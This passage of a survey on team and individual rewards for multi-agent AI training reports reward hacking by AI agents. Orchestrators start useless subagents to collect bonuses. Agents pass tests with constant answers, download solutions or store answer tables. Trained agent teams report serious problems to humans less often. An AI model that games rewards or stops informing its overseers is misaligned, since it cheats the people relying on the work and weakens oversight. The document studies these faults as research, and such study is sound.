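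Zhang and colleagues' explanation works only for successful attempts. They claim that the formula favours short dialogues after failures too, but their own calculation implies the opposite, because the larger weight also increases the penalty on each turn.

The researchers removed the division and added two terms to the learning signal. The first gives a turn credit for its influence on the next turn. The second applies when the reasoning agent discards its earlier replies and starts again. It is positive if ignoring those replies makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely. The researchers then undid one change at a time. The table shows their results, averaged over the four sets of mathematics problems in this test.

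| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.2% |
| ReMA, final result only | 41.0% |
| All three changes | 50.0% |
| Division by number of turns put back | 45.0% |
| No credit for influence | 43.6% |
| No reward for restarting | 47.2% |

With only the final result as its reward, the team did worse than a single agent. It did better than the single agent only when it had both the corrected formula and the credit for influence. No version combined the corrected formula with the final result alone, so the table does not show how well the plain shared reward would work without the error. Some of the problem sets are also small. On one set of 30 problems, the full method solved two more than ReMA.

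Influence is an imperfect proxy for a useful contribution, because a confident mistake can change the next message as much as a good idea does. The reward for influence therefore has to remain small enough for the final result to outweigh it.

### Adding credit to the team's result

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, a method for teams in which a planner hands out subtasks to workers that use tools such as web search. Each agent's reward is a weighted sum of three parts:

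- The team's result is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and every agent gets it.
- Marginal credit is the team's result minus what it would have been without that worker's contribution. The planner gets a share of the average credit of its workers, with negative values counted as zero.
- The tool reward measures how many of the agent's tool calls were valid.

The paper describes the marginal credit as an approximation of the Shapley value, but the credit is calculated by removing one worker from the finished team, without averaging over the different orders in which workers could join. This makes it much closer to a difference reward. The distinction matters when workers duplicate each other's work. If two workers find the same essential fact, removing either one changes nothing, so both get zero credit, whereas the Shapley value would give each of them half.

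The other parts of the reward can also encourage the wrong behavior. An agent that makes no tool calls gets 0 for tool use, so if valid calls score above 0, an unnecessary search can raise its reward. The planner's share ignores negative credit, so assigning a subtask to a harmful worker lowers the planner's reward less than it should. The weight on the team's result limits both problems, but the designer has to choose that weight along with the others.

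With an 8-billion-parameter model, SHARP averaged 32.6% on four sets of research questions. MATPO, an earlier method that gives all agents only the team's result, averaged 30.8%, and a single agent trained with GRPO averaged 27.9%. SHARP's lead over MATPO ranged from 0.2 to 3.8 percentage points across the four sets. These comparisons are between complete methods, so SHARP's extra reward terms may explain only part of the difference. MATPO's result also shows that a team trained without individual credit can do better than a single agent.

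## What happened to the team reward in large training runs

Most of the language-model experiments compared several versions of the reward, using small models and one kind of task. Companies that train larger models on many tasks usually publish a single training recipe. Their reports describe which terms the designers added to the team reward and which faults the agents exploited, but rarely include a second run with one term removed.

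### A bonus for starting subagents

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from Moonshot AI, describes a model that can split a task among subagents working in parallel. A main agent, the orchestrator, decides whether to start subagents and what each should do. According to Kimi's announcement, the model can use up to 100 subagents and up to 1,500 tool calls.

The orchestrator's reward had three parts:

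r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

- r_perf measures how well the whole system did the task.
- r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents.
- r_finish is the rate at which subagents complete their subtasks.

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the two bonuses count.

The designers added r_parallel because the orchestrator tended to do all the work itself, which they call "serial collapse". An orchestrator that has not yet learned to divide a task well may get worse results when it delegates, so training it only on the task result can lead it to stop delegating. The lazy robot in the warehouse had a similar problem, because its first attempts to help lowered the team's deliveries.

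The bonus rewarded starting subagents whether or not they were useful. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and each subagent earns 0.02. An orchestrator that starts 50 useless subagents and gets the answer wrong earns as much as one that works alone and gets it right. *Kimi K2.5* calls this "spurious parallelism" and classes it as reward hacking. Zhang describes r_parallel as a reward for real gains in speed, but Moonshot calls it an "instantiation reward", and useless subagents could earn it only if it rewarded starting them.

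The completion term weakens the incentive to start subagents that never finish anything, but an orchestrator could still collect both bonuses by handing out fifty trivial subtasks. The designers therefore reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that only the task result counted by the end. Unlike potential-based shaping, these bonuses add a total that depends on what the orchestrator does, so they can change which policy is best while their weights are above zero.

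Zhang interprets the two bonuses as temporary aids, useful until the orchestrator has learned to delegate and harmful afterwards. But Moonshot did not publish its schedule for reducing their weights, and Zhang found no principled way to choose one in the other work surveyed. The orchestrator may go back to working alone if the bonuses end too early, and it has more time to learn to exploit them if they last too long.

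### Counting only the longest branch

Moonshot also encouraged parallel work by changing how it counted steps. In each stage of a task, it counted only the orchestrator's steps and those of the slowest subagent. Suppose a task requires reading 12 documents, at 10 steps each. An agent working alone needs 120 steps. If the orchestrator uses one step to start four subagents and each reads three documents, the count is 1 + 30 = 31. Under a 50-step limit, the orchestrator and its subagents can finish the task, but the agent working alone can't.

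Eight more subagents that do nothing would leave the count at 31. Because they neither help nor hurt under this measure, even a small bonus would make adding them worthwhile. The step limit therefore could not replace the completion term.

During training, accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose. In broad web searches, the trained system scored 79.0% on a measure that combines accuracy and completeness, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and was up to 4.5 times as fast. The designers had also chosen training tasks that were hard to finish one step at a time. The bonus, the step limit and the choice of tasks all favoured parallel work, and the published results do not separate their effects.

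Other designers have made similar additions. According to Zarov and colleagues, the training of *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) adds a collaboration bonus and a penalty for slow work to the team's result. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026), which describes a smaller system, adds rewards for correct formatting, parallel work and efficiency. The system receives the full bonus for parallel work if the number of calls in a round reaches a threshold, and no bonus otherwise. Calls beyond the threshold add nothing to the bonus, which limits the damage from useless calls.

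### Why Moonshot trained only the orchestrator

The subagents in Moonshot's system were copies of earlier versions of the model and did not learn during this training. *Kimi K2.5* gives two reasons: unstable training and the difficulty of telling which subagents deserve credit for a right answer or blame for a wrong one.

Because the subagents are frozen, the orchestrator treats their answers like web search results. It can learn to ask clearer questions or to give a difficult subtask to two subagents, but the subagents can't learn to write better reports or to be lazy. Moonshot's run had only one learner, so it provides no evidence about how several learners behave when they share a reward.

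### Nine agents with one reward

Zarov and colleagues let every agent learn when they trained Avalon-M1-Mini, a model with 120 billion parameters. One agent acts as chief executive (CEO) and can hire up to eight specialists. They all run on the same network and differ only in their instructions and in what they have read and done so far. The agents share files and a message board and can read one another's full records.

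The team's reward is the sum of what its members earn from the task before a deadline. Like GRPO, the algorithm compares attempts within a group, using 16 attempts per task and one advantage for the whole team.

Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 tests outside the training set rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. This average includes both single agents and teams with up to two, four or eight specialists. After training, teams of up to nine agents beat a single agent on 12 of the 16 tests and scored 3.6 percentage points higher on average across all 16.

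Teams also use far more computation than a single agent. Zarov and colleagues therefore tested a single agent that had to produce as many tokens as the team before it could submit an answer. They also tested eight agents that worked separately, with the same model choosing among their answers. The table shows four of the tests.

| Test | One agent | Team of up to nine | One agent, as many tokens | Eight separate agents |
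|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad-style proofs | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| Professional tasks | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| Difficult web searches | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| Command-line tasks | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |

On the tests where the team beat the ordinary single agent, a single agent with extra tokens achieved about four fifths of the team's gain. The team's advantage in speed was clearer. By a calculated measure that ignores waiting for servers, the team took about a third as long as the single agent with extra tokens and just over half as long as the eight separate agents.

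These results show that nine agents can learn useful teamwork from one undivided reward, but not that this is the best way to train them. Zarov and colleagues report no run with per-agent credit, and they lacked the computing power to train only single agents on the same tasks in a separate run. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) gives some reason to expect that better credit assignment would improve results. In its system for research tasks, the only team reward is for the correctness of the final answer, but a separate method corrects how much credit each subagent receives for it. The trained models gave better answers on five sets of tests.

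Training Avalon-M1-Mini also took very large batches, which grew from 200 task groups per step to as many as 900. With 16 attempts per group, that is 3,200 to 14,400 attempts per step. Zarov and colleagues used such large batches because the undivided reward signal is noisy, and they doubt that the method alone would work for hundreds of agents.

### Did the agents become more cooperative?

During training, the share of attempts in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%. The share in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. A shared reward should encourage this kind of behaviour.

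Part of the increase could simply be due to longer attempts. The average attempt lasted 1.3 hours at the start of training and 2.5 hours at the end, so agents had more time to make at least one offer or write at least one review. The evidence for an increase in reviewing is stronger, because the number of tokens agents used for it per hour also roughly tripled.

The helpfulness did not carry over to every situation. In the stag hunt game, each of eight agents chooses between a small guaranteed payoff and a larger one that it gets only if at least six agents choose it. The share choosing the larger payoff fell from 98% to 56% during training. The agents mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff more often in their written reasoning, but that reasoning did not become more selfish. Each agent in this game collects its own payoff, so an agent that trusts the others can end up with less than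 a teammate that chose the guaranteed payoff, which cannot happen with a shared reward.

### Penalties added to the team's result

Zarov and colleagues set a deadline, which rose from two hours to just over five during training, instead of rewarding agents for working in parallel. A team that divides the work well can earn more reward before the deadline, so the task reward itself favours useful delegation. Teams get no extra reward for finishing early.

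They still added several penalties and exclusions:

- Each attempt has a limit on the number of specialists, and the team loses points for every specialist below that limit. If the limit is eight and the CEO hires five, the penalty is three times a weight that the designers choose for each environment.
- A tool call in the wrong format costs 0.1 points for every token in that turn.
- A tool call that produces an error costs 0.05 points per token.
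- In several environments where agents can lose points, the algorithm ignores attempts that earn no reward at all, to discourage agents from doing nothing.
- The algorithm also ignores text in which an agent repeats itself many times over, and turns that put a tool call in the wrong place.

The hiring penalty serves the same purpose as Moonshot's bonus for starting subagents and has a similar weakness. A CEO can avoid the penalty by hiring specialists who contribute nothing. Zarov and colleagues describe no completion term and no plan to phase the penalty out, but they do not report that useless hiring became a problem.

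The penalty also encourages hiring on tasks where a small team is better. In one test on 51 difficult programming problems, teams with up to two specialists solved 35.3% and teams with up to eight solved 23.5%, a difference of six problems. The test does not show whether the penalty had trained the CEO to hire too many specialists.

Ignoring inactive attempts keeps training from reinforcing inaction when every active attempt does badly. If 15 teams lose money on a betting task and one places no bets, the inactive team has the best result, so the agents would learn to do nothing and never learn to bet well. But doing nothing is sometimes right. In a test that involved betting over a sports season, the trained single agent lost about 4% of its money and the largest teams lost about 23%, so both would have done better by not betting. Zarov and colleagues do not say whether they ignored inactive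 attempts in the betting environments, so this exclusion may have had nothing to do with the losses.

### Faults in the task rewards

All of these additions rely on the original task reward being sound. Avalon-M1-Mini trained in 147 environments, each with its own tasks and scoring, and many had faults. Every one to three days during training, Zarov and colleagues searched tens of thousands of attempts for suspicious patterns, such as many identical scores. They also rebuilt the work from the three best attempts in each environment to see what it did.

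By the end, they had made 305 fixes in 114 environments. Many of these were for crashes or broken tasks rather than exploitable rewards. The table lists the reward hacks by type, and some environments had more than one.

| Fault | Environments |
|---|---|
| Feedback or error messages revealed part of the answer | 60 |
| A constant answer earned much of the score | 16 |
| Agents passed off existing software as their own | 15 |
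| Agents could find the solution in files or online | 14 |
| The reward itself was badly designed | 11 |
| Agents stored the answers to known test cases | 2 |

In one environment with a constant-answer fault, agents wrote a graphics driver. In 93% of the visible tests of one part of the driver, the correct result was a failure to compile, so a driver that always reported failure passed all of these. The top three attempts scored between 0.71 and 0.76, with about 80% of the score coming from this trick, while the best honest driver scored 0.37. In another environment, a program that printed "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 attempts ended with exactly that result.

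The 11 badly designed rewards included some that grew with the number of tool calls and some that were as high for passive or losing play as for active or winning play. Rewarding each tool call is especially risky when the team's reward is the sum of its agents' rewards. If every call earns 0.01 points, one agent that makes 100 pointless calls earns 1 point, and nine such agents earn 9. The usual fix was to give the reward only at the end of the task, or to compare the result with what a passive player would achieve.

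A single agent could have exploited any of the faults in the table, and neither sharing the reward nor assigning credit more precisely would correct them. Zarov and colleagues do not report whether teams exploited these faults more often than single agents did.

Some other faults arose in 24 environments where agents interfered with one another by using the same files, counters or grading programs at the same time. When such a fault produces a score of zero, the algorithm treats the zero as a real failure and makes whatever the team was doing less likely.

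Closing one loophole often led agents to another. In one set of programming tasks, the researchers removed the solutions from the stored project history. They later checked 66 attempts and found that in 24 of them, agents had downloaded the project or its solution from the internet. Those 24 attempts averaged 0.58 points, compared with 0.05 for the rest. Zarov and colleagues took such cases seriously partly because MacDiarmid and colleagues had found in 2025 that models that learn reward hacks in coding tasks can also start to misbehave elsewhere.

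### Making trivial answers worthless

The main lesson Zarov and colleagues drew from the constant-answer faults was to score trivial policies before training. A policy that always passes, always fails, returns nothing or gives the same answer every time should earn about zero.

For tasks where each case is either valid or invalid, they used a measure called Youden's J:

J = (share of valid cases judged correctly) + (share of invalid cases judged correctly) − 1

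The next table applies it to a task in which 93% of the cases are invalid.

| Program | Share of all cases correct | J |
|---|---|---|
| Calls every case invalid | 93% | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0 |
| Judges 80% of each kind correctly | 80% | 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 |

Counting correct answers ranks the constant program above the one that can actually tell the cases apart, and J reverses this.

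Less careful corrections can fail. In an environment that tested cryptographic software, the reward multiplied the two shares instead of adding them. A constant answer then earned nothing, but a coin flip earned 0.5 × 0.5, or a quarter of the points. In a simulation, a program that guessed this way would have scored about 12,200, eight times as much as a partly working reference program.

These checks need no training, so a designer can do them before paying for a run, much like Knox and colleagues' comparison of a parked car with one that crashes. But they catch only the simplest exploits. In an environment where agents had to write a compiler, one agent used an existing compiler to compute the results for the known test programs, then stored them in a table. It scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289. Testing constant and empty answers would not have revealed this exploit,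 because a table of stored answers is not a trivial policy. Zarov and colleagues' full remedy was to generate new test programs for each attempt.

### Fewer reports to humans

Zarov and colleagues also tested how the agents behaved when they could warn someone outside the team. In one scenario, the agents can take control from a human committee. In another, other agents press them to join a cyberattack that would earn credit for an impossible task. In the third, engineers have to decide whether to sign a falsified safety report. The scenarios reconstruct features of the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The evaluation organisation METR reported in August that isolated agents in that attack had co-ordinated over an improvised message board.

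The agents almost always refused to do harm. None took control from the committee or joined the attack, and at least 99% of the engineers refused to sign. But they became less likely to tell a human.

| Scenario | Measure of reporting | At step 50 | Later in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control | Runs with a complaint to an inspector or the committee | 100% | At most 7% from step 100 |
| Cyberattack | Runs in which an agent alerted the evaluation team | 77% | 20% at step 100, 0–3% from step 150 |
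| Safety report | Engineers who refused to sign and told the regulator | 68% | 36–38% at steps 165–170, 53% at step 200 |

Reporting stayed low in the first two scenarios. In the third, it returned to 68% at step 190 before falling again, and the difference between steps 50 and 200 was not statistically significant. The agents generally still recognised the problem. In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent considered alerting the evaluators in 97% to 100% of runs up to step 180, and in 70% of runs at step 200.

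Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because nothing in training rewarded it. Contacting an outsider takes time without improving the team's score, and the deadline makes that time more valuable. If the designers want agents to tell people about serious problems, the reward leaves out part of the true objective, as the reward for Alice's robot left out lava.

The researchers acknowledge that their experiments do not establish this cause. They did not train a second model with a reward for reporting, or test one trained only as a single agent. An individual reward based on task results would not have given credit for reports either, so the decline is not evidence that individual rewards would have been safer. Zarov and colleagues also cite a study in which single agents reported wrongdoing less often when their tasks were more complex or they had other options.

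Cheating that seems to result from teamwork can have another cause. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test and forbade them to write code just to pass it. In the first round, before agents could see any teammate's work, 33% of those in teams broke the rule, compared with 7% of agents working alone. The difference came from a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received the same sentence, 44% (30 of 68) cheated.

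Zarov and colleagues plan to try rewarding agents for reporting problems to outsiders. The reward would need to distinguish justified reports from false alarms. If every report earned a reward, agents could collect it by reporting harmless tasks, just as Moonshot's orchestrator could collect its bonus by starting useless subagents.

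## Rewards from language models and human feedback instead of hand-written formulas

Designers can describe the task to a language model and have it write the reward as code, or they can learn a reward from people's judgements of how a team behaved. With either method, they still have to choose between team and individual rewards. Generated code can give every agent the same reward or different ones, and people can judge the whole team or each member.

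### How a language model writes a reward

The designer gives the language model a description of the task, the quantities the simulator can measure, and often an example reward function. The model writes a new function, and a standard algorithm trains agents on it. The model then receives a summary of the results and revises its code. After several rounds, the system keeps the version that produced the best agents.

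In *CRAFT*, Choi, Ryu and colleagues (2025) built such a system for pairs of robots. A language model first divides the task into at most five subtasks and writes a reward for each. After training, a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, judges from snapshots and position data whether the robots have succeeded. If they haven't, it receives the learning curve of each reward term and suggests changes to the reward. Each subtask's reward can be revised up to three times.

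In one subtask, two robot arms had to raise a pot by 5 centimetres. The reward multiplied the square of the pot's height in metres by 80, so this lift earned only 80 × 0.05² = 0.2 points, while keeping the pot level had a weight of 2. The vision-language model's feedback was that the reward for lifting was too small. The next version used the height itself instead of its square, raised its weight to 200 and halved the weight on keeping the pot level. The same lift then earned 200 × 0.05 = 10 points, and the arms learned to do it. Human designers adjust their rewards by similar trial and error.

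### Results with two robots

Choi and colleagues tested three tasks. In Gate, two four-legged robots have to pass through a narrow gate without colliding. In Seesaw, one robot climbs to a platform while the other acts as a counterweight. In Lift, two arms raise a pot by 10 centimetres without tilting it more than 30 degrees. The table shows how often the robots succeeded, averaged over the best three of five trials.

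| Reward | Gate | Seesaw | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the simulator's developers | 0.6% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Example given to the language model | 0% | 4.2% | 9.3% |
| Eureka: revisions, no subtasks | 83.3% | 15.0% | 41.3% |
| CurricuLLM: subtasks, no revisions | 27.8% | 21.8% | 25.3% |
| CRAFT: subtasks and revisions | 78.3% | 59.3% | 94.7% |
| CRAFT's final reward, no subtasks | 15.0% | 24.7% | 8.0% |

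Leaving out the two worst trials makes every method look better. On the seesaw, only three of CRAFT's five trials produced robots that ever succeeded, so its average success rate over all five was about 36%, compared with about 13% for CurricuLLM. Eureka, an earlier system, also searched fewer candidate rewards than usual, nine instead of 80.

Much of CRAFT's advantage came from making the tasks easier to learn. With the same final CRAFT reward for the pot task, the arms succeeded 8% of the time when they trained on the whole task from the start and 95% of the time when they worked up to it through subtasks.

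The language model was prompted to design a reward "for team, not a single agent", but this did not guarantee a shared reward. The example reward for the pot was one number for both arms. In one version of the seesaw reward, however, the code kept a separate number for each robot and rewarded only the climber for progress towards the platform. This individual term is sensible because the other robot has to stay behind, but other terms have to reward that robot for staying.

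### Generated bonuses in a shared kitchen

Urgun and Gungor combined shared and individual rewards. In their version of Overcooked-AI, two agents share 20 points for every soup they deliver. A language model writes programs that add individual bonuses for intermediate steps. It wrote four programs, received the results, and then wrote four more. The next table shows the average points from soups, excluding the bonuses.

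| Kitchen | No bonuses | Best of first four | Best of second four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 | 180 | 188 |
| Forced Coordination | 32 | 55 | 103 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 | 102 | 153 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 | 322 | 381 |

The gains were largest in Forced Coordination, where the agents have to hand each other ingredients, and in Coordination Ring, where they easily get in each other's way. Here the shared reward was correct but hard to learn from, and individual bonuses helped. The experiment didn't compare the generated bonuses with ones written by a person, so it doesn't show that the language model was a better designer. Nor does it show that individual bonuses were better than shared ones, because no version shared the generated bonuses equally.

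The language model also received measurements of how the bonuses affected the two agents. One was the imbalance in bonuses, from 0 if both agents collected the same amount to 1 if one agent collected everything. In Forced Coordination, it fell between the first and second set of programs. Another measured whether the agents earned their bonuses at the same moments, which Urgun and Gungor call "incentive alignment". This is different from alignment with the team's reward, because two agents that earned a bonus whenever they blocked the same corridor would get a perfect score.

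### Choosing among generated rewards

Urgun and Gungor chose the best program using only the points from soups, and they argue that this prevents reward hacking. It does stop a program from winning merely because its agents collect many bonuses, but behavior that the soup score ignores can still get worse. In Cramped Room, the second set's winner delivered more soups than the first set's, but it also made more invalid deliveries, 0.75 per game compared with 0.25.

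Choosing the best of several candidates also favours those that scored well by chance. Urgun and Gungor report variation only between games played by the same trained agents, so it doesn't show how much the results would change if they repeated the training. Liu and colleagues saw a related problem in MLREF, their system for improving reward code. When they removed parts of the system, the rewards that scored well during the search often did worse in the final test.

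CRAFT uses a vision-language model to decide when a reward is good enough. Choi and colleagues compared the model's verdicts with the simulator's measure of success in 35 runs of the final tasks. The model rejected all 23 failures but accepted only 7 of the 12 successes. Rejecting a success leads to extra training, whereas accepting a failure would stop the revisions too early. Twenty-three failures are too few to show that the model never accepts one, because a model that accepted one failure in ten would still have about a 9% chance of rejecting all 23. The verdicts on subtasks are harder to check because the subtasks differ between trials. For one subtask, the prompt included an instruction not to be "too strict".

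A precise measure of success can also be incomplete. Choi and colleagues had Eureka select rewards by how often the robot arms lifted the pot. Arms trained with the selected rewards often twisted around the pot and its handles, and in the two weakest successful trials they often lifted it through accidental contact instead of a stable grip. These movements could count as success in the simulator but would be hard to use on real robots.

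### The argument for ending reward engineering

In *The End of Reward Engineering*, Su, Sun and Yu (2026) argue that hand-written rewards for teams are becoming obsolete. They imagine designers who spend weeks tuning a reward for warehouse robots, only to find the robots earning points by repeatedly picking up and dropping the same screw. They want designers to state goals in ordinary language instead and let a language model produce the formula.

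Advocates of using language models to produce rewards give three reasons. A phrase such as "collaborate efficiently" keeps more of the designer's meaning than a weighted sum does. A language model can revise the reward as the agents' behaviour changes. And because language models learn from human writing, their rewards should be closer to what people want. The main evidence is Eureka, whose rewards did better than those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks.

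Su and colleagues acknowledge that most of this evidence concerns single agents. They propose five experiments but did not run them. One would compare generated and expert-written rewards for teams and record how long each took to design. Another would increase the number of agents from two to 50 to see whether the same description still works.

The results from CRAFT and Overcooked-AI support the second reason best. CRAFT did better than CurricuLLM, which never revised its rewards, and the second set of cooking programs did better than the first. The results give less support to the idea that ordinary language is enough, because the prompt for lifting the pot already expressed much of the goal in numbers. It included the required height, the maximum tilt, functions for measuring both, and a complete example reward with its weights.

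The twisting arms are evidence against the third reason, because a language model wrote those rewards too. Su and colleagues also concede that "agents should cooperate" could mean sharing resources, staying out of each other's way or actively helping. Both team studies used only two agents, and neither compared the time designers spent with the time it would take to write a reward by hand.

Newer models will probably write better rewards than GPT-4o, which CRAFT used. When Liu and colleagues replaced a 2026 model with GPT-4o in MLREF, average performance on three tasks fell to 41% of its previous level. But even a better model needs to be given a success criterion.

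### Learning from comparisons

People can often tell which of two recordings shows better teamwork, even if they cannot write a formula for it. A common method assumes that a person prefers recording τ to recording τ′ with probability

P(τ preferred) = e^R(τ) / (e^R(τ) + e^R(τ′)),

where R is the total reward that the person implicitly gives each recording. If R is the number of parcels delivered, a person would prefer three deliveries to two about 73% of the time. The algorithm adjusts a neural network until its rewards make the observed choices as likely as possible, and agents then train on those rewards.

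For a team, the designer has to decide whether to ask for judgments of the whole team or of each agent. Suppose two recordings show the two robots at the heavy door. In the first, both carry and make one delivery each. In the second, one holds the door while the other makes three deliveries. Someone judging the team would prefer the second recording, but someone judging only the robot that held the door might prefer the first, because that robot made a delivery in it. Asking about each agent separately can therefore recreate the individual reward that failed at the door.

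Judging the whole team avoids this but gives less information about individuals. *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025) points out that one agent's good action can cancel out another's bad one in a team comparison. Its method uses a language model to do the ranking and splits the joint ranking into a separate one for each agent.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (2026) uses a separate teacher for each agent but adds the learned rewards together, so the agents train on a shared reward. This is risky because comparisons show the size of a difference only through how consistently people choose. If the two robots' teachers are perfectly consistent, a gain of two deliveries for one robot looks as large as a loss of one for the other, and the sum no longer shows which recording is better for the team. The method penalises cases where an agent's preferred behaviour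 lowers the estimated team return, which may reduce such errors.

### What the recordings have to show

In *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied which recordings an algorithm needs if it cannot collect new ones. They proved that recordings of an equilibrium alone are not enough for several agents, although recordings of the best policy can be enough for a single agent.

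For example, suppose every recording shows one robot carrying and the other holding the door, for three deliveries. This is an equilibrium with the heavy door but not with the lighter one, where the team does better if both carry. The recordings are identical for both doors, so no algorithm could tell from them whether the second robot should start carrying.

Zhang and colleagues show that it is enough for the data to cover the equilibrium and every policy change one agent could make while the others keep theirs. With ten agents that each choose once between two actions, that means 11 combinations instead of all 1,024. However, this coverage guarantees only an approximate equilibrium, which may not be the team's best result. In the climbing game, data that covers the outcome worth 7 and every change one agent could make from it would not include the outcome worth 11.

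They then tested different mixtures of recordings on tasks including Overcooked and Reference, in which each of two agents has to reach a landmark that only the other agent knows. Higher scores are better.

| Recordings | Overcooked | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Experts only | 3.4 | −29.0 |
| Three quarters experts, one quarter random agents | 35.3 | −18.8 |
| Half experts, one quarter random, one quarter experts with one weaker teammate | 221.8 | −18.8 |
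| Equal parts experts, random agents, weaker teams and experts with one weaker teammate | 238.9 | −18.9 |

Experts alone gave poor results because the network had no examples of bad teamwork to compare with the good. The network can also learn to reward habits that experts happen to share, such as their opening moves. The mixture made little difference in a third task, Spread. In a fourth, Tag, which needs precise movements, the share of experts mattered more than variety.

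The high Overcooked scores also depended on a penalty for actions that were rare in the recordings. Without this penalty, agents scored zero even with the most varied mixture. Some of their success may therefore have come from imitating the recordings rather than from the learned reward.

No people took part in these comparisons. Zhang and colleagues simulated a separate preference for each agent from the rewards already in the games, then trained the agents on the sum of the learned rewards. *MisoDICE* (2025) warns that labels based on summed individual rewards can favour poor teamwork. In StarCraft, agents may collect points for attacking while neglecting their own health and positions, and lose the battle. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) examines what happens if someone tampers with the labels, and calls research on human feedback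 for several agents "remarkably limited".

### Comments on a team's behaviour

In *M3HF*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked people for comments instead of comparisons. Three agents prepare salads and share 200 points for each correct delivery. Up to five times during training, a person watches videos of the team and says what should change. A language model assigns each comment to one agent or all of them and fills in a template to turn it into a reward.

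One comment was that the red chef should be responsible for getting the onion. The system turned this into a reward that rises as the red chef gets closer to the onion. On its own, that reward is highest if the chef stands beside the onion forever, so other terms have to make the chef move away. The system raises the weight of the newest reward if the team's original score improved and lowers it otherwise.

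In a kitchen with a partition, the full method averaged 102.7 points. It averaged 68.7 without the adjustment of weights and 43.1 when people commented only at the start of training. Watching the agents seems to have helped people comment on mistakes the team was making. Wang and colleagues also wrote three individual rewards by hand before seeing the agents' behaviour. The most successful, which rewarded picking up or chopping any ingredient, reached 94.9 points after 1,000 rounds of training, compared with 27.4 for the team reward alone. The method with comments had passed both after 400 rounds.

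Wang and colleagues tested poor feedback by telling a struggling team that it had nothing to improve. The team did only slightly worse than agents without feedback. But that comment contains no instruction, so the test doesn't show how well the system works when it is given bad advice.

### Where the specification problem goes

With these methods, the designer can still misspecify the prompt, the judge or the score that selects or weights the rewards. But the methods can make the designer's work easier, because the selection score doesn't have to be easy to learn from. It can be a simple team result, such as the number of soups, while a language model or a person's comments supply more detailed rewards for individual agents.

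But that score can be wrong. In the fire-exit example, a search that scored rewards by deliveries alone would give higher scores to those that lead one robot to stand in the doorway. Trying more candidates would make the search more likely to find such a reward.

A person watching the video might notice the blocked exit and tell the robot to move. Wang and colleagues' method would turn this comment into a reward. If the robot obeyed, deliveries would fall from three to two, so the system would reduce the comment's weight. This rule protects the team from bad advice, but it would also weaken a correct objection to the original reward.
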